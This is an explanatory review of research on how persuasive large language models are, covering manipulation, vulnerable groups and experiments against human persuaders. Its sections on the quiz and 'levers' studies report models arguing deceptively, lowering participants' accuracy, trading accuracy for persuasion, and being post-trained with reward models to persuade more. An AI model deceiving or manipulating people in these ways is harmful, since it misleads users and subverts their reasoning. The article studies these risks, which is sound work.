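# How persuasive large language models are, and what that means for children, people with low AI literacy and people under authoritarian rule

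## What is being measured, and what makes a group vulnerable

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. A chatbot is an LLM that a company offers as a conversation partner, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask chatbots about homework, symptoms, loneliness and elections, and the replies can change what they believe or do. Researchers have mostly studied this effect in adult volunteers in a few democracies. It is still unclear how much chatbots influence children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments, or what harm that influence does to them. Authoritarian governments are those that voters cannot remove and that restrict the press and the opposition.

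Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily harm them, since they may have learned something true. A dishonest attempt to persuade can also be wrong even if it fails. For example, a person who sees through a dishonest sales pitch and buys nothing can still have a fair complaint against the seller.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion is influence through communication that aims to change what a person believes or does, and that the person can, at least in theory, resist. Coercion removes that possibility or makes the consequences of refusing unbearable, as a threat of violence does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental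 shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. A guilt trip is another, and it need not contain any false statements. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives a patient facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push the patient into an ill-informed decision.

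Other cases are less clear, and philosophers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. A teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative without tricking anyone. If manipulation were any influence other than argument, dressing up for a job interview would count. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, is telling the truth but may still be exploiting a quirk of judgment. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

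Manipulation can be defined as persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, for instance through deception, guilt or false urgency. This working definition fits most of the research but leaves borderline cases, as any definition probably would.

Many accounts also require that the manipulator intend to manipulate, which is hard to apply when a program writes the words. If somebody has instructed or trained a model to argue for a given position, the model is "steered" and the intent is that person's. An unsteered model has no such goal, but its replies may still flatter or frighten. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulation through the features of the text and its likely effect on the reader. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's AI law, similarly recognise that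 a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data without its maker wanting that.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, even if it fails, because it tries to subvert the person's own deliberation. It does outcome harm only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against her interest. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an honest argument that persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, when that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The Commission discusses the opposite case, in which a therapeutic chatbot improves smokers' health by helping them quit, but does so with subliminal cues (signals too faint to notice) rather than reasons.

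Most persuasion experiments measure changes in belief or behaviour, not either kind of harm directly. The same change could mean that a participant learned a fact or came to believe a falsehood. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for roughly this reason, since it includes any change in belief or behaviour, whatever caused it. Researchers also cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants to test whether a chatbot can cause it.

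### How an experiment measures a changed mind

In the basic design, participants state an attitude, a computer randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a control condition, and everyone then states the attitude again. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used this design in the closing survey of a longer study. Immediately before and after a chat, participants answered three questions about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. The chatbot argued against the participant's view in one group, while the other group chatted about their impressions of autumn. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation.

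The control group is there because people answer the same question a little differently on different days. Someone who gives an extreme answer one day tends to give a more moderate one the next, even without talking to a chatbot. In many experiments the model argues against the participant's first answer, so this shift looks like persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used this design and gives it as the reason its raw before-to-after changes are not clean estimates of cause and effect.

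The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group does. If the control group makes small talk about autumn, the experiment measures the whole effect of hearing the argument. If the control group reads a static message, such as the one-sided information cards in the Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the experiment measures only what conversation adds.

Studies report persuasion either as the change in people's average rating of a statement or as the change in the share of people who agree with it. It matters which one a study uses, because the same conversations can give different numbers. In an invented example, 200 people rate the statement "the town should close its main street to cars" from 0 to 100, and both halves of the sample start at an average of 50. Afterwards, the 100 people who argued with a chatbot average 58, and the 100 who chatted about gardening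 average 52. The effect is 6 points on the scale, which researchers often write as 6 percentage points. They also use percentage points for the share of people on one side. If 55 people in the first group now favour closing the street, against 47 in the gardening group, the effect is 8 percentage points.

A *standard deviation (SD) effect* is the movement divided by the usual spread of answers in the sample. If the answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, a movement of 6 points is 0.25 SD. This makes it possible to compare a study that uses a five-point scale with one that uses a hundred-point scale, but it can mislead when comparing populations. If answers are closer together, with a standard deviation of 12, the same 6-point movement is 0.5 SD. People in a country where nearly everyone gives the official answer could therefore look twice as persuadable even if their answers moved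 by the same number of points.

Attitudes are also different from actions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures them separately, using signatures on a real petition among other measures. Someone who already agrees with a cause can't move much further on an attitude scale but may still be persuaded to start acting on it.

### Four ways harm can fall unequally

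Epidemiologists study what makes groups vulnerable to disease, and their terms also apply well to persuasion. *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility* (Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead, 2018) separates exposure to a hazard, susceptibility to it once exposed, and the capacity to respond afterwards. For persuasion, it helps to add how much harm being wrong would do.

Exposure is whether, and how often, a person encounters persuasive content. Suppose two women have a worrying rash, and one calls her doctor while the other, who has no doctor, asks a chatbot every evening. The second woman may be just as sceptical as the first, but she encounters more bad advice because she gets advice more often. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) lists people with limited health literacy, language barriers or no reliable access to care among those most exposed to AI health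 guidance.

Susceptibility is how much a message affects a person once they are exposed to it. Suppose a talking toy tells a father and his four-year-old that it will be sad if anyone switches it off. The father reaches for the switch anyway, but the child, who is more susceptible, bursts into tears.

People also differ in how soon someone corrects their mistakes. If a student repeats a chatbot's mistake about an exam date, a classmate can correct it within the hour, but someone studying alone who knows nobody else on the course finds out on the day of the exam. The last difference is how much harm an error does. Wrong advice about a parking fine irritates a person with savings, but it can leave someone without savings unable to buy food the following week.

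A group can rank high on one of these factors and low on another. Diderichsen and colleagues note that in many countries better-off people are more likely to drink heavily, but disadvantaged people are more likely to die from alcohol-related conditions. Measuring only how much people drink would therefore misidentify the group at greater risk. In a Danish study they cite, men who had more than 28 drinks a week had more alcohol-related disease than men who had 14 or fewer, by 577 cases per 100,000 person-years among the well-educated and 866 among those with little schooling.

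A group can also suffer more harm without being more susceptible to false claims. Take two invented towns of 1,000 people, where one in ten of those who see a chatbot's false claim about a loan believes it. In the first town, 200 people see the claim and 20 believe it. Friends and bank clerks correct 10 of them, and the other 10 lose $50 each, or $500 in total. In the second town, people rely on the chatbot more, so 400 see the claim and 40 believe it. They have fewer people to ask, so only 8 are corrected. The other 32 lose $200 each, or $6,400 in total, which is nearly thirteen times the first town's loss.

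In real cases, these factors can't simply be multiplied, because they can affect each other. A person who trusts a chatbot probably uses it more, so susceptibility increases exposure. Diderichsen and colleagues describe statistical methods for separating such interactions, but warn that they need a lot of data. Comparing subgroups in persuasion experiments also requires a lot of data.

### Why the three groups might differ

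Children could be worse off than adults in every respect. The European Commission reasons that their stage of development limits their ability to judge what is real and what intentions lie behind an AI system's replies, and that they easily form attachments to such systems. This matters especially for companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or characters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) argues that harms that are rare or mild among adults can become severe among children, above all when a system shapes emotions, relationships or a sense of identity. Children also depend on adults for correction, and those adults may never see the conversation. According to *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), children already use AI mainly by voice, whereas most persuasion experiments have used text.

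*AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they get wrong and who can instruct them. Knowing who can instruct a system probably matters most for persuasion. Psychologists have long held that people resist more once they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them, and a user who doesn't know that a company or a government can tell a chatbot to favour one side has no reason to look for a motive. Highly educated people, such as judges, can also have low AI literacy.

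AI literacy is harder to measure than to define. A test might include a question about whether a chatbot's operator can give it instructions that the user never sees. On a self-report scale, people might rate how far they agree that "I can tell when a chatbot is biased", which measures their confidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only 3 of which tested performance. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes self-rated and tested literacy as often uncorrelated or only weakly correlated, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is about that mismatch. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that self-ratings are still useful, provided that nobody treats them as proof of skill. A study that relies on them can classify overconfident users as highly literate and so mistake an effect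 of confidence for an effect of knowledge.

The case for treating people under authoritarian rule as vulnerable rests more on government control of information than on psychology. A government that controls the press may also control the output of permitted chatbots, which can make its messages hard to avoid and corrections hard to find. Long experience of propaganda could make people more susceptible by leading them to believe it, or less susceptible by making them cynical. The consequences of being persuaded are also unusual, because in such a country it can be more dangerous to voice a true belief than to hold a false one.

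None of these groups is uniform. A 5-year-old may think the voice in the speaker is alive, while a 16-year-old knows it is a program, can argue with it about politics, and can hide the conversation from her parents. A programmer in Beijing may understand how developers steer a model and be able to use foreign ones, while a villager in the same country may hardly use chatbots but have nowhere to check what they tell him. The groups also overlap. The villager may have a daughter who does her homework with the chatbot on his phone, and she is both a child and a person living under authoritarian rule.

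Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, go further and object to fixed lists of vulnerable people. They argue that vulnerability depends on the combination of person, situation and form of exposure, so the same user may be robust against false claims but defenceless against flattery. They make a partial exception for minors, because a chatbot that shapes what a child expects of relationships may leave no sign in the dialogue, in which case age is the only warning available. Lists also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act, the law that the Commission's guidelines interpret, prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or socio-economic situation. This rule covers children, but it covers low AI literacy only indirectly, through poverty and disadvantage, and it does not list life under an authoritarian government.

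### What each kind of evidence can show

The persuasion experiments are mostly survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to have a particular conversation. These give good estimates of the conversation's effect but cannot show how often it would take place, because people might never give a chatbot that attention at home without being paid. A field experiment lets people use a chatbot as they choose, perhaps for weeks, and averages the effect over everyone assigned to it, including those who never met the persuasive content. If one user in ten meets an argument that moves each of them 10 points, a survey experiment would measure the 10-point effect on those users, while a field experiment would measure the 1-point average effect across all users.

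Many experiments also test moderators, which are traits such as age or trust in AI that make an effect larger or smaller. Researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation but not to an age or a level of AI literacy. If participants with lower AI literacy change their views more, the cause could be their literacy or something correlated with it.

Most evidence on children comes from other kinds of research. Developmental psychologists study selective trust, which is how children choose whom to believe. Usually, a child first sees which informants are right and which are wrong, and researchers then observe whom the child asks. These experiments isolate a cause well, but their sessions are very different from months with a companion chatbot. Surveys, chat logs and incident reports are closer to ordinary life. They show what children do and what has gone wrong, but seldom whether the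 chatbot caused it, and incident collections include only what someone noticed and reported.

Much of the evidence on authoritarian rule concerns models' answers rather than their effect on readers. An audit study asks a model the same questions under different conditions, such as in different languages, and compares the answers. It can reveal a slant, but not whether readers believed it. Research on state-coordinated media, meaning news and commentary that a government scripts or selects, does look at audiences, but it covers newspapers and broadcasts. People in such countries may also give interviewers a safe answer rather than say what they believe.

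Few studies directly test the people of most concern, partly for ethical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites ethical concerns as an obstacle to testing manipulation in realistic settings, and those concerns are greater when participants are children or could go to prison for an opinion. So a claim about these groups often combines several findings: an audit finds a slant, a survey finds that people ask about the topic, and an experiment on adults in another country finds that slanted text changes opinions. Each finding may be solid, but the conclusion still depends on the untested assumption that the people surveyed would respond like the people in the experiment.

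## Experiments that set language models against human persuaders

A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points is less remarkable if a person arguing the same case can move them as much. Researchers therefore have some participants chat with a model and others chat with a person who argues for the same conclusion, then compare the average change of view in the two groups. More recent experiments use better models and more skilled human persuaders, including world champion debaters.

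### Early contests with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged ten-minute written debates on American social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics were divided into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them. Combined with the two types of opponent and whether the opponent had the personal information, this made 12 conditions.

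When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people. In the debates where GPT-4 had the data and one side was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 64% of the time. Without the data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The article first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference now narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

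The human opponents set a low standard for comparison, since they were ordinary participants defending a side they hadn't chosen, with no reward for winning. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* used more skilled human persuaders, but single messages instead of conversations. This 2025 experiment, with 4,955 participants, compared messages by GPT-4 with messages by persuasion experts on issues that divide Americans. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts overall and beat them on some issues. Telling it to write as a supporter of one of the political parties made no significant difference. The experiment did not test GPT-4 in live conversation against someone with a reason to win.

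### Paid persuaders in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz so they could tell whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. Each of 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. A fifth worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a chat window, either with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 people who were paid when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

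For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

When Claude argued for an answer, participants chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was small when the persuader was arguing for the truth, at 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans. When the persuader was lying, participants resisted more often than not, but the gap was larger, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans.

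Because the questions had right answers, the experiment comes close to measuring outcome harm, though on a small scale. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 78.0% with a truthful human persuader and 82.4% with a truthful Claude. It fell to 62.4% with a deceptive human and 55.1% with a deceptive Claude, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as a human's did.

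The follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a more mixed result. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both experiments had included. Overall, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3% of the time, which is not a significant difference. The difference for truthful arguments was not significant either. DeepSeek did better only when the aim was to deceive, with 34.7% against 28.2%. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments. In the full follow-up, which also had questions about finance and conspiracy theories, DeepSeek's deceptive arguments still cut accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

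The models' advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, because the models became less persuasive and the humans did not. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

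People seem to have been learning to distrust the models, because the decline came mainly from questions on which the model was lying. In another analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference to later answers. These analyses were exploratory, and the model lied about half the time, which made distrust easier to learn. Users would have far fewer chances to notice the problem with a chatbot that was reliable about nearly everything but slanted on one subject.

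Even with a financial reward, the human persuaders wrote little, typing about 14 words per question against about 70 from Claude. They were probably a better benchmark than people offered no reward, but they were not professional persuaders.

### Donation appeals and campaign advertisements

Organisations that want to persuade people mostly send them fixed messages, and two papers from 2026 compare models with such messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short social media posts asking for donations to American cancer charities. Readers saw six posts, three by people and three by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, without knowing which were which, and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus.

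In the first experiment, 16 students with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. The 658 readers gave an average of 14.2% of the bonus to each post by the model and 12.7% to each post by a student. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote the human posts and competed for $10 prizes, and the 642 readers gave an average of 13.3% to the model's posts and 10.5% to the human ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but the bonus was ten cents, so they amount to about 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. None of the human writers was a professional fundraiser. Posts tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised more than a general appeal in the second experiment but not in the first.

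In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people in two experiments. They report that the models outperform standard campaign advertisements, but the only human comparison was a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, used only in the first experiment. In it, an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the models raised it by an average of 20.3.

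The same experiment was meant to include a second video, arguing against a higher minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. Chen and colleagues moved those people into the control group and instead used a figure from an earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. The second experiment, which used newer models, had no human comparison.

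A video can't reply to objections, and a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 words, whereas the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 over seven turns. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from the conversation itself, or from holding people's attention for longer. The reason may not matter to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but the result does not show that a model argues better than a person who has the same amount of time.

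The experiments give better evidence about differences between models. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8, and the order was the same for both policies. All four moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. This may reflect the participants more than the models, because each model argued against whatever the participant already believed.

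### Tournament winners, canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding contests so far between AI and human persuaders. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

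The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a sample of the British public. The second was made up of talented amateurs, whom the researchers found by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 competitors and inviting roughly the top tenth. The third consisted of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The fourth was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters jointly chose the ten policies they expected to argue best. All but the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

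The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The effects are changes in the average rating compared with the control group, and each lead has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
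| Tournament winners | 87 | £24, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | £30, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Skill clearly helped, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as members of the public did, but they still moved people less than the models did. Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, leaving out the canvassers. The best individual, a debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, still 4 points short of the AI average in the same experiments. The models were also more persuasive on all ten policies. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

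Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI that had outperformed them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest for any human group, although the improvement was small enough to be chance. They trailed the models tested in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

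Limiting the AI narrowed the gap more than coaching the humans did. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some models wait about 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words. Those models did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. At equal speed and length, a model is about as persuasive as a very good debater. Its lead depends on how much it can write, which fits the theory that models persuade by giving more information.

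The chat rules may have exaggerated that difference. Persuaders could not paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply, so the debaters had to compose every message on the spot. A campaign office that could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate than the canvassers did, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. Claude's lead over the canvassers was much bigger than the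 lead Caffier and colleagues found, perhaps because Claude talked with each person for ten minutes instead of writing one short post. However, participants were only deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The models were still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. A single conversation with a very persuasive model therefore has a small lasting effect on an adult's political opinions. These experiments did not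 test whether the effects of many conversations add up.

### Why a meta-analysis found no overall difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in how persuasive models and people were. The pooled estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.09. On a hundred-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, that would be about half a point.

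The date of the search explains much of the contrast with the later experiments. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, before any of the contests with debaters and canvassers. Of their 12 estimates, five come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none comes from a model newer than Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 compare single messages, so the model could not answer objections or add arguments over several turns. The studies also measured different outcomes. Some measured attitudes, the quiz measured choices, and one asked readers how effective a vaccination message seemed, rather than testing whether it persuaded them.

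Nearly half of the participants come from one earlier study by a team that included Chen, Kalla and Le. It found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a Claude model of the time and campaign advertisements. When the three ran a very similar comparison with later models, the models were more persuasive than the advertisements. This is fairly good evidence that models have become more persuasive, although some of the change could have other causes.

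The average also conceals large differences between the studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between their results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. When they analysed the effects of the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together, conversations favoured the models more than single messages did. But that analysis fits five effects to 12 results, and they warn that the patterns it found may be noise. The pooled estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do in a live chat. It is a better guide to single written messages, where the model had only a slight advantage even in the recent donation appeals.

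### What the results mean when the human is a parent, teacher or friend

"More persuasive than humans" fairly describes how models perform when a paid adult volunteer spends a quarter of an hour typing to a stranger about a public policy. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a commentary for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the models' lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention as well as winning arguments. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives this conclusion some support, as it found that stealth persuasion by AI had little effect on political views.

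None of these experiments compared a model with a parent, a teacher or a friend, so nobody knows which would be more persuasive. A parent differs greatly from the human persuaders who were tested. A child has years of evidence about whether her mother is usually right, and her mother can return to the subject tomorrow or settle it by taking the phone away. A teacher can have the class test a claim for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that an advantage over strangers may not carry over to people the listener already trusts. But familiarity can also make someone less persuasive. A teenager may dismiss her father's warning about a diet because he always says that sort of thing, yet accept the same warning, or the opposite advice, from a chatbot that seems to have no stake in the matter.

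Each participant talked to either a model or a person, whereas people in families and classrooms normally hear from both. The results therefore don't show what happens when a chatbot says one thing and a trusted adult then says another. The models' lead over debaters is a poor guide to that situation, because the adult may only need to raise a doubt to counter the chatbot.

Often a chatbot has no human competitor. For a 13-year-old who asks one a question she would be embarrassed to ask anyone she knows, the relevant comparison is with having no such conversation. Measured that way, the effect on British adults was about 13 points immediately afterwards. That figure cannot be applied to her directly, because everyone in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was at least 18, and the ten policies they discussed are very different from the things a teenager might want to keep private.

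Text also suits the models, because the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. A model that talks aloud has to speak at a pace its listener can follow, so it would lose much of the advantage that disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the model down. People might also be more convincing when the listener can hear or see them, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The difference between text and speech matters most for young children, who use AI mainly by voice and would struggle to read a 294-word reply.

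The participants were also mainly American or British. Hackenburg and colleagues used British policies, while Chen and colleagues and Caffier and colleagues used American ones. Hölbling and colleagues found that the older studies had also recruited mostly Americans. Unlike many people under authoritarian rule, these participants can look up a political claim or argue about it with a neighbour without much risk.

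## Experiments on what makes a model persuasive

Competitive debaters were as persuasive as the models once the models had to write as slowly and briefly as people do. This suggests the models had been more persuasive because they could supply more information, but the contests varied little else. Other researchers have changed a model's size, training, instructions or information about the listener one at a time, and some have tested whether a model is just as persuasive when it argues for something false.

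### The "levers" experiments

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The abstract's total of 76,977 is the number of responses across three experiments. These came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

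*Post-training* is training applied after a model has learned from raw text. The researchers tried two kinds to make models more persuasive. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, a separate "reward model" learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

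The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing (a technique called deep canvassing), or supply facts and evidence.

The table gives the main results. The last column concerns accuracy, which turned out to move in the opposite direction in most cases.

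| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | -12.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | -2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | -10 to -16 in the most persuasive models |
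| Information about the participant | +0.4 | – |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 to +3.6 | – |

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than one might expect. The 1.6-point gain is the estimate for all the models together. Among freely downloadable models that had all received the same post-training, the gain was 1.8 points. Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones, but each company post-trains its models in its own undisclosed way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, although both were probably much larger. Its persuasiveness also differed from that of the other version of GPT-4o, presumably because of post-training, since the two were thought to be the same size.

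When a reward model chose among its draft replies, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or company could therefore obtain a persuasive model without using the largest ones or getting permission from the firms that make them. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because each model's drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

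A smaller experiment found nearly the reverse about training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 SD more persuasive than those of the same model without that step. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no detectable additional effect. But this further training used single arguments and participants read fixed texts, whereas the larger experiment's reward model had learned from whole conversations and chose a new reply at every turn. GPT-4's texts were also no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments. It seems safe to conclude that post-training can make a model more persuasive, but which kind works best is less certain.

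Studies also conflict on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the levers experiments, a message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a chat with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. The levers experiments had much larger samples, so their estimates probably deserve more weight.

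### How the persuasion seems to work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues favour the explanation that models persuade by making many specific claims in a conversation. Suppose a woman opposes a new railway because of its cost. The model answers within seconds with a budget figure, a comparison with another country and an estimate of future fares. She can't check any of these during the chat, so she has to judge them by how plausible they sound. She then objects that the line would destroy farmland, and the model responds with four claims about farmland. After several rounds she has run out of objections, and it would be reasonable for her to move some way towards the model's position if the claims were true.

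Several results fit this account. The instruction to use facts was the most successful of the eight, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Under the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction.

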